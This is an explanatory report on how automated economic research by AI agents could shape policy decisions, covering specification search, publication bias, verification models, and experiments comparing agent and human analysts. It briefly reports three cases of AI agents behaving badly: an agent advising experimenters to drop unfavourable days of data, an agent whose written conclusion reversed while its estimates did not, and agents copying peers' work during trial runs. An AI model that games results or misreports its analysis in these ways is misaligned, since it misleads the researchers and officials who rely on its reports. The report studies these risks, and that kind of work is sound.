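# How automated research in economics and social science could affect policy decisions

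## From a study to a policy decision

Automated research in economics and social science is empirical work in which AI systems make most of the analytical choices and do most of the work. These systems, called AI research agents, are language models with tools that let them find data, write and run analysis code, and draft a report with little or no human help. Many of them run on coding agents, which are programs such as Claude Code and Codex that write and run code. The AI company Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of the respondents, 20% used a coding agent more than once a week, and among economists 39% did. Respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to such tools, so the sample probably overrepresents people who are curious about them.

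Governments and public agencies use economic and social research when they set wages, taxes and benefits, and some of that research has always been wrong. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) describe exploring alternative analyses as now "inexpensive and scalable", so good and bad studies can both multiply. Whether this changes any decision depends on what happens between the study and the decision, and on how much choice researchers have in how they conduct a single study.

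### One question, many defensible answers

A policy evaluation estimates a policy's effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the policy. For example, researchers studying how a minimum wage rise affected teenage employment can count teenagers' jobs after the rise if they have the right data, but they can't observe how many jobs there would have been without it. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating that number.

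Economists most often build one with a method called difference-in-differences. The analyst takes places that raised the wage and places that did not, measures how employment changed in each over the same period, and subtracts:

effect = (change where the wage rose) − (change where it did not)

The subtraction gives the right answer only if employment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the wage increase. No test can settle whether that is true, because the increase did happen.

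*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of minimum wages and teenage employment. Between 2001 and 2007, the US federal minimum wage stayed at $5.15 an hour while several states raised their own. The study compares 584 counties in states that first did so in 2007 with 1,377 counties in states that never went above the federal minimum in those years. It estimates that the increase lowered teenage employment by 2.77%. The counties in the first group were more populous, better educated and less poor, and adjusting for such differences changes the estimate to −3.66%. A more serious problem is that in 2006, before any of these states had raised their minimum wage, teenage employment in the first group was already falling by nearly 4% relative to the second. If the same relative decline would have happened in 2007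 anyway, subtracting it (3.8% after the adjustment) eliminates the whole estimated effect.

An analyst could therefore defend an answer of −2.77%, −3.66% or roughly nothing. Each comes from a different specification, which is a complete set of choices about data, sample, variables, statistical model and method of inference. Other choices shift the result further. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, used all the states that raised their minimum wage in the period and found teenage employment 5.2% lower on average, against 3.7% lower from a more conventional model. The method of inference affects how much confidence to place in an estimate. For a closely related sample, *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) reports an effect of about −4.9%. The usual formula makes this estimate look very secure, but recomputing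 it with one state left out at a time gives a strikingly different margin of error.

The choice can reverse the policy conclusion. In *Do Minimum Wages Really Reduce Teen Employment?*, Allegretto, Dube and Reich (2011) first applied the standard model to US household survey data for 1990–2009. They obtained an elasticity of −0.118, meaning that a 10% rise in the minimum wage goes with about 1.2% fewer teenagers in work. When they let employment trends differ between regions and states, the elasticity became 0.047, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They prefer the second figure because states that raise minimum wages already had weak teenage employment in the two years beforehand, so the standard model counts an older trend as an effect of the policy. Critics replied that such regional controls discard too much information, which Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016) dispute with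 further data in *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*. Wang and colleagues note that, after decades, there is credible evidence on both sides.

### How choices turn into misleading evidence

Freedom to choose how to analyze the data does no harm when an analyst chooses for good reasons and reports the alternatives. P-hacking is trying several specifications and reporting the one that gives a wanted or statistically significant result. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. If a policy has no effect and an analyst runs twenty independent tests, the probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Specifications that share a dataset are not independent, so the true probability is usually lower, but an analyst who tries enough of them will still probably find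 a significant result.

An AI agent can search for a favourable result itself or suggest ways for people to find one. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff run experiments comparing two versions of a product. The experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days.

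Publication bias is the tendency for striking or significant results to be published more often than null ones. It can occur even when every analyst is honest. If a hundred teams each test a policy that has no effect, about five will get a significant result by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If journals publish only those five, every published study will report an effect that does not exist.

Honest analysts also disagree when nothing filters their results. A nonstandard error measures how far an estimate would move if a different competent analyst had done the work, whereas a standard error measures how far it would move with a different random sample. The term comes from an experiment by Menkveld and colleagues, recounted in Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), in which 164 finance research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same data. The spread between teams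 rivalled the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis. In a similar exercise on social policy, 73 teams could not agree on whether the effect was positive or negative. The natural response is a multiverse analysis, which runs all the defensible specifications and reports the whole range. This takes a great deal of labour when people do it; the finance experiment took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work.

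### The links between study and decision

The path from a study to a decision has six stages: production, filtering, synthesis, uptake, decision and correction. They are unusually easy to see in the case of the UK minimum wage, because one body, the Low Pay Commission, gathers the evidence each year and publishes its reasons for the rates it recommends.

The first step is producing the research. The Low Pay Commission commissioned four research projects to inform its work in 2025, in addition to any research that academics and interested parties chose to write. Automation lowers the cost for all of them, including industry groups and campaigns that could never have afforded an econometrician. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has gone furthest in automating this work. According to *HLER* (2026), the project's system picks the question, retrieves public data,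 writes the code and drafts the paper, but it risks hallucinating hypotheses and doing too little to check whether a study is feasible.

Reviewers and journals filter research, as do evidence clearinghouses in public policy, which catalogue and rate studies of government programmes. In Anthropic's survey, users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than comparable colleagues, but had not submitted more papers to journals. The difference may arise because early adopters are more productive people. Whatever the cause, more working papers mean more unfiltered research, because researchers post them before any reviewer has read them.

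The filters differ a good deal. In *What makes research adoptable at scale?*, Spohn, Linos and colleagues (2026) counted 22 distinct criteria across 14 clearinghouses, though some clearinghouses use only two. When they applied their own criteria to nearly 16,000 policy research documents, only 14% counted as credible evidence of a programme's effects. The rule that mattered most required at least two credible studies of a programme. Under it, 115 combinations of programme and outcome were classed as "effective" before manual checks; accepting a single study raised the number to 1,421. Agents could supply the missing second study for hundreds of programmes, which would be a gain if the new studies used fresh data and independent judgement. But a second study that repeated the choices of the first would satisfy the rule without adding much information.

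Evidence synthesis, which combines many studies into one summary for a decision-maker, also leaves room for choice. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) gathered 70 published papers on US minimum wages and employment and asked the researchers for their preferred estimates. Of these estimates, 79.2% were negative, and 46.2% were negative and significant at the 5% level. Yet economists summarising the same literature have variously concluded that minimum wages do not reduce employment, that the evidence is mixed, and that most of it points to job losses. Neumark is a party to the dispute (he or Shirley wrote or co-wrote 11 of the papers), and any publication bias in the literature carries over into a count of published estimates. Language models make synthesis much cheaper. In Spohn and colleagues' experience, the models extracted information from single documents fairly well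 but were worse at recognising when two differently worded programmes were the same intervention, which is necessary for counting replications.

Uptake is the step at which a policymaker learns of a finding and lets it affect a belief or a decision. It can depend on personal contact. In October 2026 Nye Cominetti of the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, went to the Commission's office to talk about falling youth employment. He recounts in *Is the minimum wage to blame for falling youth employment?* (Cominetti, 2026) that he said nobody could confidently blame the minimum wage, but that the Commission should be careful anyway. Automation might change who reads the research, since a language model can summarise fifty papers for an official who would have opened none of them. It might also weaken the signals officials use to judge research, since a polished paper no longer shows that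 a trained person spent a year on it.

Policymakers usually have to decide before the evidence is settled. In its 2025 report, the Low Pay Commission judged the evidence "not sufficient" to say that recent rises in the youth rate had affected young people's employment overall, but it still had to recommend a figure. It proposed a rise of 8.5% for 18- to 20-year-olds and rejected as too risky a plan that would have raised the wage floor for 20-year-olds by over 25%. The government accepted its advice within a month. A year later, all rates were due to rise by 3.9%, as Cominetti reports in *It's good to be flexible* (2026), and the government paused its move towards a single adult rate, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (2026). More research, however good, could inform such decisions but would not settle all of them. Whether to have a target for the wage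 at all, for example, is a political decision, according to the Low Pay Commission's *Criteria for a higher NLW target* (2026).

The Commission returns to its subject every year, so it can correct a report's mistakes in the next one. Few policies are reviewed that regularly. Agents could help find errors by reproducing studies, which means obtaining a study's published results again from its own data, with its code or its described method. Any correction then has to reach the syntheses that included the study and the officials who read them, and cheaper computing doesn't guarantee that it will.

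### Four kinds of defective output

It matters at every link what exactly is wrong with a study, because a check that catches one defect can miss another entirely.

A fabricated output contains invented data, a result that no code produced, or a citation to a study that nobody wrote. A reader who looks for the data, code or study will find that it doesn't exist. A mistaken output uses real data and a real analysis, but the analysis contains an error, such as code that assigns some counties to the wrong state. To find the error, a person or program has to read the code, not just rerun it.

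When an output reports results selectively, each number may be correct, but the text leaves out other results or misdescribes the ones it includes. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that when a stated belief was added to agents' instructions, one agent's estimates barely changed but its written conclusion reversed. A reviewer who checked only the estimates would have approved that agent's output.

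Everything in the last kind of study is true and reproducible, but the same materials could have supported a stronger or broader one. An example is a minimum wage paper that reports −2.77%, by an analyst who never examined the years before the rise. (If the analyst did examine them and left them out, the paper is selectively reported, but readers can't tell which happened.) Checking for false statements won't reveal the weakness, so somebody has to know, or work out, what the better study would have contained.

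### What officials do with research

The chain of links is a simplification. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the habit of picturing a lone decision-maker who starts with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it. Carol Weiss, who studied for years how the US government used social research, had already distinguished between different meanings of research use in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki summarises in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*.

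Sometimes officials lack a piece of information, a study supplies it, and they act on it. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned studies to do this routinely. Using a study this way requires, among other things, a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and clear and powerful findings that arrive while those people are still deciding and do not conflict with strong political interests. Automation could help with timing and with fitting a study to local circumstances, but there is no obvious way for it to reduce political opposition.

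More often, in her account, research influences policy through what she called enlightenment. Over years, concepts and generalisations spread among informed people and change how officials think about an issue, though no single finding settles a decision. Wrong generalisations spread this way as readily as right ones, and sensational work can crowd out the rest. Any damage automated research does this way will be slow and hard to trace, and retracting a single paper will not undo it.

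Officials also use research selectively to support positions they have already taken because of their interests or ideology. A flawed study used this way did not cause the decision, though Weiss acknowledged that findings with existing supporters are more likely to affect the outcome. Neumark and Shirley find it unsurprising that advocates on each side of the minimum wage debate emphasise the studies that suit them. If AI agents make studies cheap to produce, advocates who can't find a suitable study can commission one.

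### Three expectations

No study has yet followed an automated finding through all these links to a policy outcome. Researchers have examined the links separately, in different settings and with different methods. Any expectation about the whole process therefore has to combine their results, and there are three broad, competing expectations.

One possible effect is harm to policy. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, observes that agents can search through specifications quickly and with little effort, but also widen the range of hidden choices behind a result. If flawed work grows faster than the capacity to check it, more of it should reach officials, though policy would suffer only if they act on it.

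Another view is that automated research will change little. If most studies "come and go without leaving any discernible mark", as Weiss wrote, then producing more of them may mostly add to the number that go unread. This view does not easily explain any case in which one flawed paper influenced a government's decision, or the slow influence that Weiss thought was more common.

The remaining expectation is that automation will improve research. Shin proposes logging every step of an agent's search and testing the winning method on data held back until the end. The log would expose choices that human researchers seldom record. Gao and Xiao estimate that an automated multiverse analysis costs tens of dollars per paper. At that price, a journal or ministry could require one before relying on a result, but the benefit depends on someone making it a requirement.

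## What theory predicts when studies become cheap

When an extra study costs almost nothing, researchers can make more attempts for each result they report, and readers can give each report less attention. Statisticians and economists have models of both changes, and one example with round numbers is enough to explain most of them.

### A thousand policies

Suppose governments evaluate 1,000 policies, of which 100 help and 900 have no effect. The evaluations use a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only benefits and wrongly finds one for 5% of the policies that have no effect. They also have 80% power, so they detect 80% of the policies that help. The evaluations produce 80 real successes and 45 false ones, so 64% of the reported successes are real.

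Suppose an AI research agent runs ten independent specifications for each policy and reports only the best result. For a useless policy, the chance that all ten tests come out negative is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the 900 useless policies, or 361, appear to succeed. Nearly all of the 100 helpful policies succeed too, but the share of reported successes that are real falls to about 22%.

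This overstates the damage because real specifications are not independent. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) instead counts the effective number of independent analyses, which can be much smaller than the number an agent ran. If ten specifications are equivalent to only three independent ones, the share of findings that are real is about 44%.

| Effective number of specifications per policy | Real successes | False successes | Real share |
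|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 3 | 99 | 128 | 44% |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 22% |
| 100 | 100 | 895 | 10% |

By the last row, a reported success is almost no evidence that a policy helps, because an official who picked policies at random would also choose a helpful one 10% of the time. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) derives the same limit for unlimited specification search. It also shows that larger samples alone cannot make the share of successes that are real very high, even when nobody searches. With perfect power, the example would give 100 real successes and still 45 false ones, so 69% would be real. A stricter significance threshold of 0.5%, with samples large enough to keep power at 80%, would raise that share to about 95%.

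How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that adopting a useless policy does as much harm as adopting a helpful one does good. If 64% of reported successes are real, an official should adopt every policy reported to work. If only 22% are real, an official who knows this should ignore the reports, and so misses 100 helpful policies. An official who still believes the share is 64% will adopt those 100 along with 361 useless ones.

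The best-known argument of this kind comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which was about biomedicine. Nobody in his model has to search for a favourable result. If *n* honest teams test the same hypothesis and readers notice any team that finds an effect, the share of real findings is

R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses (here 100 to 900), α is the significance threshold and β is the chance of missing a real effect. With ten teams, this again gives 22%. Ioannidis treats bias separately, as the fraction *u* of analyses that should have found nothing but end up as findings because of how someone designed, ran or reported them. In the policy example, a bias of 0.1 lowers the real share from 64% to 39%, and a bias of 0.3 lowers it to 22%.

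Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular because, in their view, the model gives studies so little evidential weight that hardly any could be convincing. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that even without bias most findings would probably be false outside large randomised studies. The model also sorts hypotheses into true and false, a simplification that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* revisits. This simplification suits policy poorly, since a policy can help a little or a lot. The percentages in the table therefore indicate the direction of the effect and are not forecasts.

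### The best of many estimates

Selection also distorts estimates of how much a policy helps. If no policy has any effect, the largest of 10 independent estimates will still average about 1.5 standard errors above zero. The largest of 100 will average about 2.5, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2. Suppose that studies of training schemes estimate employment effects with a standard error of two percentage points. If none of the schemes has any effect, the best-looking of 100 would appear, on average, to raise employment by about five points, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about six and a half.

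Picking the largest estimate also exaggerates real effects. For a test to have 80% power in the policy example, a helpful policy must have a true effect of about 2.5 standard errors. The largest estimate among the 100 helpful policies would average about 5 standard errors. An official who chose the policy with the largest estimate would almost always get one that works, but should expect about half the estimated benefit, which could make the policy a poor use of money.

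The effect also depends on how researchers search for significant results. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes fast p-hacking, which draws essentially new data until a result is significant, from slow p-hacking, which nudges a result towards significance through small choices such as where to cut off outliers. Compared with a world in which journals favour significant results but nobody p-hacks, fast p-hacking always makes published estimates more exaggerated. Slow p-hacking does so when journals favour significance only weakly, but it reduces the exaggeration when they favour it strongly. In that case most published estimates would be large by luck without p-hacking, and slow p-hacking adds smaller ones that only just reach the significance threshold.

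Both patterns may exist in policy research. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking offset as much as 54% of the publication bias in studies of behavioural nudges, but increased the bias by 27% in studies of development aid and growth. The nudge result doesn't justify slow p-hacking, because it concerns the average size of published estimates, and p-hacking still adds false positives.

An agent can search by adjusting one regression or by moving to another state, outcome or dataset, which is closer to a fresh draw. Both are cheap. *HLER* reports an average of $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees for a complete economics manuscript, so ten versions of all 1,000 evaluations would cost at most about $15,000. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) traces the risk of specification search to two conditions, cheap extra runs and many defensible choices. The paper covers experiments with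 AI agents as participants, but automated policy evaluation also meets both conditions.

### Why a hundred studies can be worth three

An obvious remedy is to average all the studies instead of picking one. How well that works depends on whether their errors are independent. If each of *n* studies has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then the variance of the average is

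s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The first term comes from mistakes the studies share, so adding studies doesn't reduce it. The second comes from mistakes specific to each study, which average out as studies accumulate. With *r* = 0.3, the average of 100 studies has a variance of 0.307s², about the same as the average of 3.3 independent studies. A million studies would be only slightly more informative, because the equivalent number of independent studies can't exceed 1/*r*.

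Studies by agents that use the same household survey share its sampling error. If the agents run on the same language model, they may also tend to make the same choices, such as using one kind of control group. A reader who treats the 100 studies as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.1s for their average instead of the correct 0.55s, overstating its precision more than fivefold.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, shows that a summary of the literature can be wrong even if only a minority of papers copy an AI system's error. He cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered wrongly on one leaderboard, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. In his theoretical model, careful papers each reach the right answer independently with some probability above one half, the remaining papers copy one AI system's answer, and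 a summary reports the majority view. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time and the AI system is wrong. If 30 of 100 papers copy it, about 56 papers are right, and so is the summary. If 40 copy it, only about 48 are right, and the summary repeats the error. The summary becomes wrong once more than 37.5% of papers copy the AI system.

Automated peer review could lower that point further. Kuhle imagines an AI referee that accepts every paper agreeing with its own answer, but only some of those that disagree. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of the disagreeing papers in this example, the summary will match the AI's answer even when careful researchers wrote every submission. His summaries just count the papers on each side. A good evidence synthesis is less crude, but it could give careful papers more weight only if reviewers knew which ones they were.

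False precision was a problem in policy analysis long before language models. In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) argued that analysts regularly express certainty about a policy's effects although their conclusions rest on unsupported assumptions or leaps of logic. He calls this incredible certitude. One form is duelling certitudes, where analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions and each side presents its own as firm. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, Manski (2019) still found exact predictions routine and statements of uncertainty rare.

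In *The lure of incredible certitude* (2018), Manski explains how unwarranted certainty leads to bad policy. Officials who think the existing analysis is accurate will not see the value of research that could improve it. They will also overlook ways of coping with uncertainty, such as trying several policies at once and learning from the results. On this reasoning, cheap research could do harm simply by making a question look settled, though experiments are needed to find out how officials respond to stated uncertainty.

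Manski prefers analysts to report bounds, because a range shows how much of a conclusion comes from the assumptions. For the minimum wage study by Wang and colleagues, that would mean reporting the whole range of defensible estimates and naming the assumption that separates them. An agent could report a range as easily as a single number. But if different sponsors ask their agents for single numbers, the result will probably be more duelling certitudes, meaning conflicting estimates that are each presented as certain.

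### Which findings are worth an official's attention

If officials cannot read every study, someone has to select which ones they see, and selecting based on results can be justified. *Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022) asks which findings a journal should publish if its only aim is to improve a policy decision. In the model, the public starts with a belief about a policy's effect. A study may arrive with an estimate and a standard error, and if the journal publishes it, the public updates its belief and chooses the best action. Otherwise, the public takes its default action. The model also includes a penalty for publishing, which can represent the attention that one study draws away from others.

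Suppose a training programme costs £200 per person. Officials doubt that it works, so their best guess of its net benefit is −£200, with a standard deviation of £500, and by default they do not fund it. A new study estimates the net benefit with a standard error of £500. Because the study is as uncertain as the officials' belief, their updated estimate is halfway between their original guess and the study's result. If publication costs the equivalent of £50 per person, the journal should publish only when the updated estimate is at least £50, which requires a study result of at least £300. Any lower result would leave the decision unchanged or improve it by less than the cost of publishing.

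When officials face a yes-or-no decision, the best rule is for the journal to publish only results that would overturn the default. When they are choosing a quantity, such as a tax rate, the journal should publish estimates that are far from prior expectations in either direction. The cut-offs depend on costs and benefits, so they need not match the conventional 5% significance threshold.

Under such a rule, readers can no longer take published estimates at face value. Frankel and Kasy prove that published estimates are unbiased only if publication does not depend on the findings. In their most extreme case, a journal publishes only results that differ significantly from zero. If the true effect is zero, none of the published 95% confidence intervals will contain it. Readers must also consider that when a paper is absent, a study may have been done but not published because it found little.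 *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) includes a similar model in which selective publication serves policymakers well if they correct for it.

Frankel and Kasy deliberately leave out researchers' incentives, so each study in their model contributes one honest estimate. Automation makes that assumption less safe. Suppose the training programme does nothing, so its true net benefit is −£200. One honest study would pass the £300 bar 16% of the time. If a researcher produced ten independent estimates and reported only the highest, it would pass 82% of the time and average about £570. Officials who took that figure for a single honest estimate would fund the programme and lose £200 on every participant. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) extends the framework to researchers who choose study designs according to their own costs and rewards, so a publication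 rule also affects which studies they conduct.

Cheaper studies do not directly change the best rule in this model, because the rule depends on how much attention results require. But if language models also read and summarise studies for officials, results require less attention, and the case for withholding them weakens. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) notes that when information takes no effort to use, withholding it cannot improve decisions on average.

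### More papers, the same number of reviewers

Several models from 2026 cover the case where writing papers takes little effort but checking them still takes a lot. In Kuhle's version, a reader can ignore a paper, check it or trust it, knowing only the author's reputation, which is the probability that the paper is correct. Checking is worthwhile for papers by authors with middling reputations, because the reader is most unsure about those. As papers multiply, they compete for a fixed amount of attention, so readers check a narrower range of them, ignoring more at the low end and trusting more at the high end. When writing takes no effort, the share of papers that anyone checks falls to zero and readers rely on reputation alone. They would then ignore a careful evaluation by an unknown think tank and trust a mistaken one from a famous institute.

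How good a reputation needs to be depends on the stakes. If using a wrong result does twice as much harm as using a right one does good, readers should trust an unchecked paper only when it has at least a two-thirds chance of being correct. The 64% chance in the policy example would fall just short of that.

In the model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), as research becomes easier to produce, verified knowledge eventually stops growing and can fall, even when editors use reviewers' time as well as possible. Researchers know the quality of their own work, but editors see only its scope, meaning how ambitious it is. Scope used to help editors identify stronger researchers because weaker ones found ambitious papers harder to produce. When production becomes easy, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, so editors have to demand still broader papers to tell them apart, and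 these take longer to review. Eventually more scrutiny goes to weaker work. Reviewers, who volunteer their time according to how much it advances science, may then offer less of it. Total welfare could still rise because research is easier to produce.

The damage may also come suddenly. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) defines the credibility of a journal's endorsement as the share of endorsed papers that make genuine contributions. When weak papers get endorsed, that share falls and endorsement becomes less valuable to good researchers. Fewer of them then submit, which lowers the share further. Once the volume of weak papers passes a critical level, the only stable outcome is that good researchers stop submitting.

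Bichler and Gopal also distinguish flawed papers from valid ones that add little. Automated checks can catch many of the flawed papers, but they will not filter out correct papers on trivial questions. If cheap research consists mainly of such papers, better error detection will not save reviewers much time. The model is about journals, so it applies less directly to officials who get their evidence from working papers or commissioned reports, where there may be no endorsement to protect.

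### The case for cheap studies

By the same arithmetic, automation can also help. Suppose that human researchers have time to evaluate only 100 of the 1,000 policies. If those 100 are typical, the researchers will find about 8 real successes and 4 or 5 false ones. Agents that evaluated all 1,000, with one honest specification each, would find about 80 real successes and 45 false ones. Evaluating more policies would not by itself lower the share of reported successes that are real, and officials would know of ten times as many policies that work.

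The share of reported successes that are real falls if the extra policies are less promising. If only 20 of 1,000 such policies help, agents would report 16 real successes and 49 false ones, so about 25% of the reported successes would be real. Those 16 could still be worth having if officials tested the reported policies further before adopting them.

Cheap studies also make replication affordable. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) accepts Ioannidis's framework and shows that replication raises the share of findings that are true. In the policy example, requiring two independent studies to succeed leaves 64 real successes and about 2 false ones, so 97% are real. With ten independent studies of every policy, officials could accept any policy that succeeded in at least four, which would identify nearly all of the 100 helpful policies and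 about one useless one. When the agent reported only the best result for each policy from the same 10,000 analyses, 22% of the successes were real.

That gain depends on full reporting and on the studies' errors being independent. A second study that merely copied the first would produce the same 80 real and 45 false successes.

Published null results could also become more common. Researchers often leave them unpublished because writing them up takes months and brings little reward, and an agent removes most of that labour. Frankel and Kasy find that a precise null result is worth publishing if more evidence is on the way, because it can stop officials from overreacting to a noisy later study. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that published failures could also teach reviewers, human or machine, to recognise failure, which they may not learn from a literature where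 more than 85% of results are positive. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis.

Agents can also challenge findings as easily as they produce them. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) asked one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a US health survey and another to find none, and both succeeded. They conclude that every such claim should come with a serious attempt to refute it, since lack of time is now a weak reason for not making one.

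Kamitani and Shirakawa favour negative controls, in which the whole procedure is run where the effect cannot exist. For a policy evaluation, an agent could invent adoption dates for states that never adopted the policy and count how often it finds a benefit. A procedure that reports the best of ten specifications would find a benefit about 40% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

Readers can also protect themselves by discounting selected results, but only if they know how many specifications were tried. An official who knows that each report is the best of ten independent specifications can require significance at the 0.5% level. That cuts the false successes from 361 to about 44 and keeps nearly all of the real ones. But if the agent actually ran 100 specifications, the same rule lets through about 355 false successes.

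These predictions therefore depend on whether the cost of learning how a result was produced falls as fast as the cost of producing it. In Kuhle's model, the range of authors whose work gets checked widens if the cost of checking falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing, and narrows if it falls more slowly. Achim likewise finds that if editors could observe quality directly, cheaper production would never reduce verified knowledge. With a complete log of an agent's attempts, of the kind Shin proposes, officials could judge how far to discount its best result. The errors of similar agents would still be correlated, so officials would also need studies that use different data or methods.

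## Experiments comparing AI analysts with human researchers

The value of a large collection of automated studies depends on how often AI agents make the same choices and mistakes. Researchers can't work this out from theory alone, so several groups have tried to measure it by giving agents data and questions that human teams had already worked on, without steering the agents towards a particular answer.

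### The human benchmark

The usual benchmark for AI analysts is an experiment by Menkveld and colleagues with 164 finance research teams, described in *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026). Every team received the same confidential record of 720 million trades in futures on a European share index, and the same six hypotheses. Each hypothesis stated that some feature of the market had not changed over time, such as its efficiency (roughly, how unpredictable price movements are) or the share of trading done for clients. The teams chose their own methods, and each wrote a short paper estimating the yearly change in each feature.

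The middle half of the estimates of annual change in the client share of trading, which the data record directly, ran from −3.5% to −2.4%. For market efficiency, which teams first had to decide how to measure, the middle half ran from −6.2% to +0.5%. The most extreme estimates were absurd, including one team's estimate that efficiency rose by more than 74,000% a year.

Such numbers arise partly because nearly 60% of the teams averaged the percentage changes from one period to the next, which gives badly misleading results with noisy daily data. For example, if a share of trading alternates between 40% and 50% from day to day, it has no trend, but its daily changes of +25% and −20% average +2.5%. Compounded over 250 trading days, that becomes growth of about 48,000% a year.

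The teams then revised their work over several rounds of feedback, and by the end the spread between them had narrowed by 47%.

### One choice, two opposite answers

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, repeated the exercise with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and quotes, about seven billion rows, for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. The agents tested six hypotheses about that market, but only the one on market efficiency was also in the human experiment. A typical agent's first report took 53 minutes and cost $3.17. The researchers kept the agents isolated from one another because, in trial runs, some had found and copied other agents' work.

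The agents did not converge on a single best method. On four of the six questions, the middle half of their estimates spanned more than three times the typical agent's standard error.

Trading volume shows how one choice can cause most of such a spread. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found it rising by about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted shares and found it falling by about 4.6%. Both answers are correct, because the fund's share price roughly doubled over the decade and people traded fewer shares for more money. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most a quarter of a percentage point. The choice between dollars and shares accounts for 95% of the variance across all 150 estimates. Even if everyone within each group had agreed exactly, the 10.7-point gap between the groups would have produced a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Every estimate was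 statistically significant, so a reader with a single report would have seen a precise result and no hint that an equally competent analysis found the opposite trend.

Agents agreed much more closely when the instructions defined the quantity to measure. The instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices. All 150 agents found that it had declined, by about 6.2% a year, and the middle half of the estimates fell within 0.43 points of each other. On market efficiency, by contrast, no single choice accounted for more than 17% of the variance. But among agents using one popular measure of it, the choice between taking absolute values and keeping the signs changed the median estimate from +1.6% to −0.6%.

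Much of the disagreement therefore came from ambiguity in the question. A ministry that asks whether a minimum wage rise reduced teenage employment creates a similar ambiguity, since an agent could count jobs or hours. The ministry can avoid this by specifying which measure it cares about, provided that someone there knows employment can be measured both ways.

The agents' choice of measure also depended on the underlying model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose a measure that none of the Opus agents used. For trading volume, 80% of the Opus agents used dollars, compared with half of the Sonnet agents. When Gao and Xiao reran the first stage with 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, 34 of them counted shares, and the spread on the volume question shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. Trading fell when measured in shares but grew when measured in dollars, so an official who commissioned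 reports only from Codex would have seen nearly all of them use the measure that showed a decline, while one who used only Opus would mostly have read that trading had grown.

### Criticism and imitation

In the second stage of the experiment, two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, criticized each report in writing, and the agent that had produced the report then revised it. According to Gao and Xiao, 42% of the agents switched to a different measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question.

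This is because each agent received different criticisms and moved in a different direction. On trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the overall median and 40% moved away from it. A reviewer who judges one report at a time may improve that report, but gives its author no reason to choose the same measure as everyone else. Where several measures are defensible, it isn't obvious that a good reviewer should encourage authors to agree on one.

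In the third stage, every agent read the same five top-rated reports and revised its work again. Four of the five reports used the same measure of price impact, which is how far trades move prices. Of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative, 58 switched, and the spread of estimates fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The remaining disagreement on the quoted spread almost vanished.

Gao and Xiao attribute this convergence to imitation, and the volume question is their best evidence. Two of the top-rated reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. It is hard to think of an analytical argument that would justify both moves. Because both measures remained in use, the overall spread on volume did not shrink.

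The examples increased disagreement on two questions. The spread on market efficiency rose from 2.4 points to 5.7, as agents adopted a measure from the top reports but calculated it in different ways. The main finding, an 80% to 99% drop in the spread, applies to agents that ended up using the same measure, not to every question.

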